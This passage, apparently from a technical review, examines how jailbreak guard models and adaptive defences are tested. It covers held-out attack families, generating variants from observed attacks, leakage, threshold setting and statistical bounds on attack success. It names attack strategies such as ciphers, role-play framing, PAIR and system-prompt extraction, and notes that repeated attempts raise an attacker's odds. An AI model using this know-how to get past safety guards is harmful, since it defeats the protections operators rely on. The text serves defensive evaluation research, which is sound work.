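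Fomin's results also show why the levels are only roughly ordered. Holding out a whole category of attack, instead of one dataset at a time, reduced average accuracy by a further 2.6 points. Accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell much more, from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the category's two datasets resemble each other and training on one had improved detection of the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. Differences between datasets of the same kind were often larger. With only the tested dataset held out, the classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% in HarmBench.

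None of Fomin's classifiers adapts after deployment, so the study provides evidence about test design, not updates. It does expose a weakness in RapidResponseBench, where Peng and colleagues used the same toolkit to generate the observed examples and both sets of test attacks. A guard could have learned patterns specific to that toolkit's output, and neither the in-distribution nor the out-of-distribution test would reveal it. Testing the updated guard on attacks from another team's collection would reveal this problem.

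### Holding out attack families

*DARWIN* tests adaptation more directly because it holds out whole strategies from a guard that keeps changing. Its attacker keeps a pool of jailbreak strategies, which grew from 50 to 200 during the experiment, and the guard retrains on attacks made from this pool. The developers saved the attacker and guard at seven stages and named each version after the size of the pool, from Attack-50 and Guard-50 to Attack-200 and Guard-200.

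The developers also reserved several families of attack, grouped by how the attacks work rather than how they are worded. They did not use these families to develop the attacker or train the guard. They applied each of 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests that were also new to the guard. Using software and manual review, they removed anything equivalent to a strategy or request used in training, and they dropped prompts that had lost their harmful intent. They then tested every guard on the same fixed set of prompts.

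Guard-50 let through 54% of these attacks, and Guard-200 let through 26%. Two comparison versions did worse than Guard-200 by the final stage. One let through 38%. Its attacker's pool of strategies had also grown, but the attacker received no feedback from the current guard when updating them. The other, whose attacker kept the same 50 strategies throughout, let through 49%.

The comparisons help explain the fall from 54% to 26%. If extra training alone were enough, the guard with the fixed pool should have improved about as much, but its rate was 49%. This suggests that much of the improvement came from variety in the training attacks. The 38% result suggests that aiming new attacks at the guard's current weaknesses also helps.

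The exact figures call for some caution because the test contained many prompts but only 30 strategies. If every strategy kept all 100 of its prompts, each strategy accounts for about 3.3 percentage points. The 12-point difference between the full system and the version without feedback could then come from four strategies that fail against one guard and succeed against the other.

These figures are false negative rates, the share of attacks that the guard missed. *DARWIN* calls them attack success rates, but no target model answered the prompts.

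"Unseen" also has a limited meaning here: the attack families were excluded from the developers' own training process. The developers started from Qwen3Guard, whose original training may have included some of the reserved families. This does not undermine the improvement, because Guard-50 had the same advantage, but the final 26% may be lower than it would be for families absent from both rounds of training.

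The result also doesn't show that a few examples of one strategy help against another. DARWIN's guard was exposed to attacks from a pool that grew to 200 strategies, and that breadth may have prepared it for new ones. A guard that has seen only three attacks, all framed as theatre requests, lacks that breadth when it faces an attack framed as a crossword clue.

The developers also ran every saved attacker against every saved guard on requests from HarmBench, producing a seven-by-seven grid of success rates. Comparing attackers against one guard shows how the attacks progressed, while comparing guards against one attacker shows whether the updates helped and whether later guards still block older attacks. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, and later attackers succeeded more often against earlier guards. For example, Attack-150 got past Guard-50 on 84% of requests.

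That 84% is not comparable with the 54% that Guard-50 let through in the test on reserved families, because an attacker in the grid gets up to 60 attempts at each request and can use the guard's decisions to choose its next move, while each reserved prompt gets one attempt. The grid also does not isolate new strategies, because a later attacker keeps most of the earlier ones. The grid shows how attacker and guard compare over time, but the reserved families are the better test of whether the guard's learning carries over to other methods.

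### Is "out of distribution" an arbitrary label?

A sceptic could object that testers can call almost anything out of distribution. The usual definition invites this. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, test data is out of distribution whenever

D_train(X, Y) ≠ D_test(X, Y),

where X stands for the inputs, Y for their correct labels, and D for how the two are distributed together. Any difference qualifies. The bookshop's radio-play requests are out of distribution, but so are theatre requests that all begin with "Hello". A developer who wants a good score can choose a mild change, and the label will not give this away. RapidResponseBench, for instance, puts Morse code and a longer many-shot prompt under the same heading.

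The standard subdivisions don't help much. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same:

P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X), while P_train(Y | X) = P_test(Y | X).

A request for malware is harmful whether it is written in plain English or Morse code. New requests, new variants and new strategies would therefore normally all count as covariate shifts, in which the input changes but the correct label does not. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for distinguishing between shifts of the same type, since their risks and the right responses to them can also differ.

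A tester has to name what changed in an out-of-distribution test. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about programs that learn by trial and error, where the test might change the starting conditions, what the program can observe or what it gets rewarded for, and the label alone does not identify which. For jailbreaks, a reader can assess the claim "a low ASR on Morse code, after seeing only Caesar ciphers and ASCII codes" because it names the change, which "a low out-of-distribution ASR" does not.

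Naming the factor answers the charge of arbitrariness but does not show how large the change was. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attacks that try to extract a developer's hidden instructions from a model. The detector was trained on three families of these attacks and tested on a fourth, and the test was repeated until each family had been held out once. It caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average and flagged no harmless prompts. In Fomin's test, which held out whole categories, the classifier correctly labelled between 45% and 70% of the prompts in each attack category.

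Both tests hold out a kind of attack, but one was very easy for the detector. All four leakage families pursue the same goal, so the detector may have learned to recognise that goal whatever the method. That would be useful, but it would also mean the held-out family was not very unfamiliar.

Testing a crude defence can help show how much the unfamiliar attacks differ from the observed ones. If a filter that only matches phrases does well on both, the difference is small. RapidResponseBench includes such a filter, Regex, and it does worse on the unfamiliar attacks, which suggests that the alterations, taken together, were substantial.

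A new dataset usually brings new topics, formatting and methods at once, so testers can't tell which of them caused a lower score in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test. They have to change one factor at a time to find the cause, but may prefer to change them all to see how a guard will perform in a new setting.

### A different use of the term

Some papers call an individual input out of distribution when a detector flags it as unlike known data. AdaptiveGuard uses the term this way when it selects inputs to learn from. But in RapidResponseBench, the tester decides in advance which attacks are out of distribution, regardless of how the guard classifies them.

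Qian and colleagues study a version of the detector's task in which the goal is to detect when a stream of attack prompts stops coming from any known attack method. Their monitor, Persist-3, compares the target model's internal representation of each prompt with those that each known method produces, and averages the evidence over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm when no known method fits for three steps in a row. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%.

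These percentages measure how often a system detects that something is new, not whether it blocks the attack. A guard that detects harmful intent might block a crossword-clue attack without detecting that the method is new, and a monitor might detect the new method but be unable to block it. In Qian and colleagues' design, an alarm sends all later prompts in the stream to stricter review. Adding this to an existing guard caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the benefit depends on the reviewer making the right decision.

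## What "a few examples" really measures

The shot count is the number of successful attacks from each strategy that a defence receives before its update. It leaves out everything else that goes into the update. With one shot per strategy, Guard Fine-tuning in RapidResponseBench received six attacks, but for most target models it trained on about 12,000 prompts, half attacks and half harmless messages. It also benefited from whatever the generator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, had already learned about jailbreaks.

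Shot counts are still useful because they show how many attacks have to succeed before a developer can respond. But readers can infer little from "one example" about how much data the defence needs, or how much of the improvement came from that example.

Sangfor's system also trains on data other than the examples it is given. For a new jailbreak technique, staff supply at least 30 examples and a written description. Ming and colleagues use the examples only to derive rewriting rules, such as the archaic vocabulary and sentence patterns of attacks written in classical Chinese. Their software then applies these rules to plain requests from an in-house, labelled pool covering ten categories of harm. A competitor with the same 30 examples but no labelled pool could not repeat the update.

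### Repeating an example or generating new ones

Peng and colleagues measured how much proliferation adds. For each strategy, they gave each defence one observed attack and varied the number of generation attempts from 0 to 1,000. They repeated the data from smaller runs until it was as large as the full set. With no attempts, the guard trained on about a thousand copies of each observed attack.

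Guard Fine-tuning had an average ASR of 12% when it trained on copies and about 1.3% with full proliferation, across the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests combined. Extra training can't explain this ninefold difference because the datasets were the same size.

The copies probably helped too. The earlier estimate of the ASR on the altered attacks before the update was 34% to 41%. If the familiar attacks started in the same range, training on copies removed about two thirds of the successes, and proliferation removed about nine tenths of the rest.

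However, proliferation added two kinds of variety at once. A thousand copies of one attack all make the same harmful request, while the generated attacks apply the strategy to many requests. The guard may have learned more about the strategy, or it may just have seen more harmful topics. In the bookshop, this is the difference between a thousand copies of the theatre request about the colonel and a thousand theatre requests about different novels. A tester could separate the two effects by adding to the copies plain requests for the endings of those other novels.

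The other defences gained less from proliferation, which roughly halved the ASR against Regex and Embedding and barely changed it for Defense Prompt. Without proliferation, Defense Prompt did better than both Guard Fine-tuning and Regex, but it fell behind as the number of generated attacks grew. The ranking of update rules therefore depends on how many attacks the benchmark lets a defence generate, even when every defence starts from the same number of observed attacks.

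Peng and colleagues also tested generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Guard Fine-tuning's ASR was about 40% lower with the most capable generator than with the least capable, though not every increase in capability lowered it. The other defences benefited little. Going from copies of the observed attacks to 1,000 generation attempts cut Guard Fine-tuning's ASR by about 89%, so the number of generated attacks mattered more than the choice of generator.

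The generators were ranked by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which may be a poor guide to how well a model writes attacks. A capable model might refuse more often or write attacks that are too similar to one another.

Training on a large amount of generated text doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) reports on a guard built from a 300-million-parameter model and trained with up to a million extra prompts. A language model paraphrased existing prompts to produce these, for instance by replacing as many words as possible with synonyms. The table gives the guard's F1 on three public test sets.

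| Extra prompts | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.846 | 0.829 |
| 100,000 | 0.589 | 0.859 | 0.776 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.554 | 0.881 | 0.855 |

On ToxicChat, a million extra prompts helped less than 100,000 did, and on WildGuard the first 100,000 made the guard worse. Proliferation may have helped more because it applies a strategy to new requests, while paraphrasing rewords the same request. The comparison is loose, though, because this guard already had a full training set and so had less to gain than one that had seen a single example.

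### Controls that separate the causes

Comparing the ASR before and after an update shows that something in the update worked. To find out which part, a tester has to run versions of the update with parts left out.

| Control | What the guard trains on | What it measures | Reported for RapidResponseBench? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | Nothing new | How often the attacks succeed anyway | Yes |
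| Harmless data only | The same harmless messages, with the same threshold reset | The effect of retraining and recalibration | No |
| Repeated example | Copies of the observed attack | What the example adds without new variety | Yes |
| Generation without the example | Attacks the generator writes without seeing the observed one | What the generator already knew | No |
| Unrelated strategy | Examples of a different strategy, and attacks generated from them | Whether any attack data would have helped | No |

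Suppose the bookshop ran all of these controls and tested each guard on fresh theatre requests:

| Version of the update | ASR |
|---|---|
| No update | 40% |
| Harmless data only | 38% |
| Unrelated strategy | 28% |
| Repeated theatre example | 22% |
| Generation without the example | 14% |
| Full update | 10% |

The full update improved the ASR by 30 percentage points, and training the guard on attacks the generator invented without an example improved it by 26. Seeing a real theatre request therefore added only four points. The bookshop could have had most of the benefit before any customer tried the trick, by generating attacks and training on them. If generation without the example had left the ASR at 38%, almost all of the improvement would have depended on seeing the attack, and the case for waiting and adapting would be much stronger.

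RapidResponseBench doesn't show which of these cases it resembles. Its generator had instructions to imitate the observed attack, but nobody has reported what the guard learns when the same generator runs without an observed attack.

Training a guard on harmless data alone can lower the ASR, even though the data contains no attacks to learn from. After training on WildChat messages, a guard is likely to give similar messages lower harm scores. The developer can then lower the blocking threshold to catch more attacks without refusing more of those messages. A tester may have to mix in some of the guard's older attack data, because a guard trained only on harmless prompts could learn to pass everything.

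An unrelated-strategy control would also help with a limitation of RapidResponseBench, which updates each defence on all its attack strategies together. If the guard gets better at blocking PAIR attacks, the PAIR example may be responsible, or the examples of the other strategies may have been enough. The previous section's test for unfamiliar attacks, which leaves out one strategy at a time, would also show whether the other examples were enough.

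### Which example the developer happens to see

The result of a one-shot update can depend on which attack the developer observes. In RapidResponseBench, the ordinary Cipher and ReNeLLM attacks each come in two forms, such as Caesar ciphers and ASCII codes for Cipher. A single example covers only one form, but the in-distribution test can contain both, so the guard may be tested on a form that was missing from its update.

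Suppose a tester repeats a one-shot update five times, each time with a different observed attack, and gets ASRs of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 22%. The mean is 6% and the median is 2%, both far below the fifth update's 22%. A tester who ran only one of the five would have had an 80% chance of reporting 3% or less.

A developer responding to a real attack must start with whatever example the attacker happened to send, and can't average over draws. If that example is the one that leads to an ASR of 22%, the service has a weak guard until someone notices. A benchmark should therefore report the worst result and every individual result, along with the mean.

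Five draws may not be enough to find the bad cases. If one example in five leads to a poor update, the chance of missing all such examples in n independent draws is

0.8^n.

With five draws, the chance of finding none is about 33%. A tester would need 14 draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The worst result also tends to get worse with more draws, so a report should always state the number of draws.

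Research on learning from small datasets suggests that large differences between draws are common. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) compares several sources of randomness and finds that when a language model learns from examples in its prompt, as in the Guard Few-shot defence, the choice of examples has the largest effect, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. When models were fine-tuned on tasks with two labels, the order of the training data and the starting values of the weights also made a difference. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) warns that such factors interact, so holding one fixed may hide the effect of another.

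Proliferation adds more randomness, because the same observed attack can lead to a different set of generated attacks each time. A thorough test would use several observed attacks and run the whole update more than once for each. If results vary more between observed attacks than between repeated runs on the same one, the developer needs better observed attacks. If repeated runs vary just as much, the generation or the training is unstable.

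Peng and colleagues tested several shot counts, including 1, 5 and 25, but they don't describe repeating the one-shot update with different examples. Their one-shot average covers up to 17 single examples, because there were six strategies for two of the target models and five for GPT-4o, so one lucky draw is unlikely to have produced the whole result. But the average doesn't show how much the ASR for a single strategy would change with a different example.

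### Validation data counts as examples too

Developers also use labelled data to choose settings, such as how long to train or how to word a prompt. If they try several settings and keep the one that scores best on a large labelled set, the defence has benefited from that set even though it never trained on it.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) showed how much this can inflate results. The paper predates RapidResponseBench and isn't about jailbreaks. It distinguishes three kinds of few-shot learning. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, developers can also use data from many other tasks. In tuned few-shot learning, the model learns from a few examples, but developers choose its settings with a large validation set. In true few-shot learning, developers must choose the settings using only the same few examples the model learns from.

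In one experiment, Perez and colleagues had nine language models complete factual statements, such as where Dante was born, after seeing five examples. For each type of fact, they tried to pick the best of about 12 prompt wordings using only those five examples, by repeatedly hiding one and checking how well the model predicted it from the other four. The chosen prompts were, on average, 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than those a developer would have picked using many held-out examples, and only slightly better than prompts picked at random.

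Some of the chosen prompts were also much worse than the average result suggests. Across model sizes, the chosen prompt had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13% compared with the average prompt. For the largest GPT-3 model, the chosen prompt did about 40% worse in one case out of 20.

Another experiment used ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples. Perez and colleagues varied two of its settings, which gave 16 combinations, and averaged the scores over eight language tasks:

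| How the settings were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best on the validation data | 77.2 |
| Average over all combinations | 73.9 |
| Cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |

ADAPET had appeared to beat two earlier methods, which scored 76.8 and 74.1. Without the validation data, it scored below both. A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better-than-average settings would take several thousand examples, far more than a few-shot method is supposed to need.

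The same problem could affect a benchmark for adaptive defences. Peng and colleagues reset Guard Fine-tuning's threshold using the training set, so that choice used no test attacks. They don't explain how they chose other settings, such as retrieving five attacks for Guard Few-shot or giving harmless prompts five times the weight in Embedding. These may have been sensible first guesses. But if they compared alternatives on attacks from the same six strategies, they used those attacks to build the defence, and the count of examples should include them.

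Detectors that aren't meant to learn from a few examples often have a large validation set. *PromptShield* (2025), which presents a detector for prompt injections, set aside about 1,000 training prompts to choose which saved version of the detector to keep. Setting aside different prompts still changed the final results somewhat, mostly at very low false positive rates. A developer who has observed one attack has no comparable validation set. Generated attacks could be used instead, but a detector that does well on them may only have learned to recognise the generator's writing.

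Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced any decision about the method, including validation examples. They also ask researchers to report all the settings they tried and how many times they ran the final test. For a defence like Guard Fine-tuning, a full report would give the number of observed attacks, generated attacks, harmless messages and validation prompts, and name the generator.

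### Leakage between the examples and the test

Leakage occurs when a defence gets information about the test that it wouldn't have in the situation the test is meant to represent. This can make the defence appear to have learned from a few examples when it had much more information.

Leakage through shared templates is the easiest kind to spot. If a guard recognises shared text, as the bookshop's phrase filter does, its score is valid for a claim about attackers who copy a published template. The shared text counts as leakage if the tester claims that the guard has learned the strategy behind the template.

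Official test sets don't necessarily prevent the problem. Fomin compared a classifier's accuracy on the official test prompts of six datasets with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on the jayavibhav dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on safeguard. The two measurements used somewhat different prompts, but the contrast suggests that training on the same source can raise accuracy a lot or hardly at all, and a tester can't tell which without leaving the source out.

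Generators are harder to check. A model that writes many attacks tends to repeat phrasing and structure. If similar models write the training and test attacks, the guard may learn those patterns. Peng and colleagues mention similarity between the two models as one possible reason larger generators didn't always help more. Holding out a dataset doesn't fully solve this. Fomin points out that the result will still be too optimistic if the remaining datasets came from the same methods. Using unrelated models to write the training and test attacks would help, as would including some attacks written by people.

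A guard may also have encountered the strategy before the benchmark began. PAIR and ReNeLLM appeared in October and November 2023, while Llama-Guard-2 and the Llama 3.1 generator came out in 2024. Either model's training data could have included text about both attacks.

Running the original guard as a control only partly accounts for this. If Llama-Guard-2 already blocked an attack because of its earlier training, that attack failed both before and after the update, so it added nothing to the improvement. But earlier training might also have given the guard information about PAIR that affected its outputs only after the update. One example could then be enough for PAIR but far from enough for a strategy new to both the guard and the generator. Most developers of adaptive defences want to know about such unfamiliar strategies.

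It is difficult to prove that a guard has seen an attack before, and a large drop in performance on new prompts isn't enough. *GuardNet* attributes protectai-v2's collapse on unseen prompts to memorised public data, but Fomin's results support the simpler explanation that the detector was designed for a different task. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector, which was trained to detect prompt injections, and it caught none of the plainly harmful requests in the collection. The unseen prompts in *GuardNet* were also plain requests, taken from JailbreakBench.

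In Young's test, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points between the public prompts and the new ones, a smaller drop than Qwen3Guard-8B's. The new prompts were therefore much harder for some guards than for others, but this doesn't show whether memorised data or prompt style caused the larger drops.

### What "unseen" means for GuardrailAgent

Prior exposure is harder still to determine for a defence that looks for published attacks on its own. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web for jailbreak datasets and research papers and stores what it finds. One part of the system checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's answer. In the main experiments, both parts ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

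Chang and colleagues filled GuardrailAgent's three stores before the main test. One held about 2,400 prompts, mostly jailbreaks, from three public collections. Another held summaries of 30 papers about jailbreaks, and the last held about 900 answers from successful attacks. With these, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, while Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%.

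The stores overlap with the test. For each of the ten kinds of test attack, the table lists the related material in the stores and the share of attacks that GuardrailAgent detected with ChatGLM3-6B as the target.

| Test attack | Related material in the stores | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | The collection it comes from | 100% |
| DevMode | The collection it comes from | 100% |
| GCG | Prompts and the original paper | 93.8% |
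| PAIR | Prompts and the original paper | 75.6% |
| TAP | The original paper | 78.1% |
| AutoDAN | The original paper | 100% |
| Combination | The original paper | 99.4% |
| Base64 | None listed | 98.1% |
| GPTFuzz | None listed | 100% |
| WildJailbreak | None listed | 87.5% |

Seven of the ten attacks have related material in the stores, so the overall result is weak evidence about new strategies. But overlap alone doesn't explain the scores, since PAIR had both prompts and a paper in the stores and still had the lowest detection rate. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its prompts. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting the prompt, whereas AIM and DevMode reuse a fixed template that the system can match easily.

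The three attacks without listed material are not all strong tests of generalisation either, since Meta's Prompt Guard also caught every GPTFuzz prompt and Llama Guard 4 caught every Base64 prompt. WildJailbreak is a stronger test, because GuardrailAgent detected 87.5% of its prompts and Llama Guard 4 only 54.0%. However, the stores contained other jailbreaks collected from online communities, and the paper describes no search for near-duplicates between the stores and the test prompts.

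It is fair for GuardrailAgent to read about attacks, since many attackers use published methods and a defence that finds those methods first is useful. But an attack that is new to the service being protected can already be in GuardrailAgent's stores, so "unseen" has to mean absent from those stores at the time of the test. The comparison with Llama Guard 4 also combines the effect of GuardrailAgent's design with the effect of its stored prompts and papers, which Llama Guard 4 didn't have. Training Llama Guard 4 on the same material would show how much of the gap comes from the design.

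Automatic collection can also bring in bad examples. GuardrailAgent flagged a harmless request for a coding exercise because it resembled a stored prompt asking a model to act as a coding mentor. That stored prompt also looks harmless, but it came from a collection of jailbreaks and the system treated it as a jailbreak. An attacker could exploit the same weakness.

Chang and colleagues also ran a test closer to learning from observed attacks. The prompt checker started with no stored material and learned only from attacks that it missed and the answer checker caught. Its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after the system had processed about 90 attack prompts, averaged over three runs. The low starting rate shows that GPT-4.1-mini's prior knowledge alone was not enough to detect the attacks.

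Ninety prompts is a small number, but the test made learning easier in two ways. For AIM, DevMode, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, later prompts closely resembled earlier ones, and detection came close to 100% after a few examples. It stayed much lower for TAP and PAIR. The attacks also came from a benchmark that applies each method to the same 160 harmful requests. A stored GCG prompt could therefore help the system detect a PAIR prompt simply because both contained the same request, and Chang and colleagues don't describe keeping the requests separate.

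The answer checker needed its own data to supply these examples, because it works by comparing a model's answer with stored answers from successful jailbreaks. The paper doesn't make clear what that store contained during the run. If it held the usual 900 answers, the system started with that data, and the 90 prompts were only part of what it learned from.

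## Scoring blocked attacks and refused users

A guard that blocks every message and a model that answers every prompt with the same apology both have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" and advises reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

Their results may include a milder version of the problem. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight publicly downloadable models, first plainly and then as jailbreaks. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. One possible explanation they give is that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Judge errors or a failure to understand the rewritten requests could also explain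 it. Updating a guard on observed attacks could also make it refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, and its ASR would then look excellent.

*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case against relying on ASR. It reviews 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and counts 20 that assess attacks by ASR alone. Its comparison table lists 14 that measure how well defences reduce attacks, and only five of those also check whether the defended model can still do ordinary tasks.

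Their own framework, Security Cube, scores a defence on the percentage cut in ASR, the change in performance on ordinary tasks, and the extra computing and time it needs. In their tests, Aligner, a defence that rewrites the model's answers, added about 30 seconds of delay, while Llama Guard added less than one second.

### Comparing defences at the same refusal rate

Most guards give each prompt a harm score and block it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, so a guard's ASR depends on the threshold.

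Suppose the bookshop tests two guards, each at the threshold its maker recommends:

| | Harmless requests refused | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 4% | 5% |
| Guard B | 0.5% | 12% |

The table doesn't show which guard is better. If the bookshop raises A's threshold until A also refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, A's ASR might rise to 8% or to 20%, so the bookshop has to measure it.

A tester can compare the guards fairly by measuring their ASRs at the same benign refusal rate, or by plotting each guard's ASR at every refusal rate. A guard whose curve is lower everywhere is better at any threshold. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many refusals the operator will accept.

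Peng and colleagues plot such curves for Guard Fine-tuning after 1, 5 and 25 examples per strategy. Their main comparison of the five defences doesn't equalise refusal rates, but this hardly affects which defence comes first. Guard Fine-tuning had both the lowest ASR and the smallest rise in refusals, so making the others less strict to match its refusal rate would have raised their ASR even further. The order of the other four is less certain.

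### How RapidResponseBench sets the threshold

Fine-tuning changes a guard's scores, so Peng and colleagues used the harmless training messages to reset the threshold so that the refusal rate stayed the same.

Suppose the original guard refused 60 of 6,000 harmless messages, or 1%. The developer scores the same messages with the retrained guard and sets the threshold so that it blocks only the 60 highest-scoring ones. If the retrained guard then stops more attacks, it must have become better at separating attacks from harmless messages, because a guard that had only become stricter would also refuse more harmless messages.

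This reasoning is sound, but the data used to set the threshold weakens it. The guard was trained to give those harmless messages low scores, so a threshold that refuses 1% of them may refuse more than 1% of new harmless messages. The refusal rate did rise slightly in the benchmark's test, which fits this explanation. Setting the threshold on harmless messages kept out of training would avoid the problem.

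Peng and colleagues also note that fine-tuning may have improved Llama-Guard-2's refusal rate partly by fitting the model to WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT messages that supplied the harmless data for both fine-tuning and testing. Llama-Guard-2 had probably never trained on WildChat before. A bank or a hospital whose users write differently could see more refusals than the benchmark suggests. Testing on harmless messages from another collection would help to show how many more, just as holding out a dataset does for attacks.

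WildChat is also an easy test because the automated filtering probably removed many of the harmless requests that a guard is most likely to mistake for attacks.

### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

After its update on theatre requests, a drama teacher staging the same detective novel asks the bookshop for help with the opening speech, which would not reveal the ending. A guard that learned to block attempts to extract an ending allows her request, but one that learned to block any mention of rehearsals refuses it. If the bookshop tests only on questions about opening hours and delivery, both guards get a perfect score.

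A tester could build similar cases for RapidResponseBench by writing harmless requests in the form of each attack. The target might have to complete a LaTeX table of rainfall figures, decode a recipe written in base64 or discuss a historical battle over several turns. A guard can catch nearly every attack and still do badly on such cases, as Sangfor's original guard did when it flagged two thirds of harmless role-play requests.

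Xu and colleagues test usefulness with logic, arithmetic, calculus and American football questions, and find that the defences that only filter prompts cause little or no loss of accuracy. But a calculus problem looks nothing like a jailbreak, so this result is weak evidence of how these defences treat the drama teacher.

Refusals on such lookalikes need a separate score from refusals on ordinary traffic. Lookalikes show more about what a guard has learned, but ordinary traffic gives a better estimate of how many users it will turn away each day. Very few people send recipes in a Caesar cipher, and a guard that blocks all such recipes inconveniences almost nobody. Harmless role-play is common, so blocking all of it would be a serious fault.

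Harmless requests can also end up among the attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A guard that blocks the acceptable ones gets a lower ASR, which counts as a better score, even though it is turning away legitimate users.

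### What a small rise in refusals costs

Attacks are usually rare compared with ordinary requests, so small changes in the false positive rate can affect many people. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 1,000 attacks a day. An update raises the guard's detection rate from 80% to 95% and its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
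| Attacks blocked | 800 | 950 | +150 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,000 | 3,000 | +2,000 |
| Share of blocked messages that are attacks | 44% | 24% | −20 points |

The update blocks about 13 more harmless requests for every additional attack it stops. It is worth having only if letting one more attack through is more than 13 times as bad as refusing one more harmless request. That is probably not true for a bookshop protecting the end of a novel, but it may well be for a company trying to prevent help with biological weapons. The benchmark can measure the two rates, but the operator has to supply the volume of traffic and decide how bad each kind of error is relative to the other.

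Measuring such low rates well enough to tell guards apart reliably also takes many thousands of harmless prompts. In a test of 1,000, a guard with an actual false positive rate of 0.1% would block one prompt on average, and a guard with a rate of 0.3% would block three. But the better guard would still block three or more in about 8% of such tests, and the worse one would block one or none in about 20%.

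### Fold reductions near zero

The same shortage of data affects the fold reduction when an update stops nearly every attack. Suppose 360 of 600 attacks succeed before an update, a starting ASR of 60%. The table gives the fold reduction for different numbers of remaining successes and the highest ASR compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Successes left | ASR | Fold reduction | Upper bound on ASR | Fold reduction at that bound |
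|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 120 | 1.3% | 46 |
| 1 | 0.17% | 360 | 0.8% | 75 |
| 0 | 0% | No finite value | 0.5% | 120 |

Two extra successes out of 600 cut the fold reduction from 360 to 120. The upper bounds of the two results are much closer together, at 0.8% and 1.3%, so the test gives only weak evidence that one defence is better than the other.

With no successes left, the fold reduction would require dividing by zero. The upper bound is still easy to calculate. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is

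(1 − p)^n.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which is 0.5% for 600 attempts. A perfect result in this test therefore supports claiming a reduction of at least about 120-fold, ignoring the small uncertainty in the starting rate.

Reporting the raw counts before and after the update avoids the problem, since readers can calculate the fold reduction or the percentage cut, and its uncertainty.

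Even an ASR of 0.5% may offer limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Before the update, when the rate was 60%, success was almost certain. The update therefore reduces the chance of success 120-fold per attempt, but only about 2.5-fold for an attacker who makes 100 attempts. The true figure depends on how independent the attempts are. If the guard always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing, so the attacker needs new prompts.

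Testers therefore have to allow the same number of attempts against the defence before and after the update. Chouldechova and colleagues show that comparing results from different numbers of attempts can be misleading. An earlier study reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, GCG, but the first figure came from picking the most promising of 392 answers to each request and the second from a single answer. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without any jailbreak, by sampling 50 answers to each plain request at a setting that makes the output very random.

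### When 600 attempts amount to far fewer

The bound of 3/n assumes that the attempts are independent. In a benchmark like RapidResponseBench, 600 attempts might come from six strategies, each applied to 100 requests. Attacks that use the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together, so the hundredth Caesar cipher attack adds much less information than the first.

A standard formula for the effective number of attempts is

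n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts per strategy and ρ is the correlation between attempts that use the same one. With 100 attempts per strategy and a correlation of only 0.05, 600 attempts are worth about 100, and the upper bound after a perfect result rises from 0.5% to about 3%.

A claim about strategies in general is even more uncertain. If a guard withstands all six strategies in a test, and those six were a random sample of all the strategies attackers might use, the share of strategies that defeat it could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Lowering this figure would require testing more strategies, rather than more requests per strategy.

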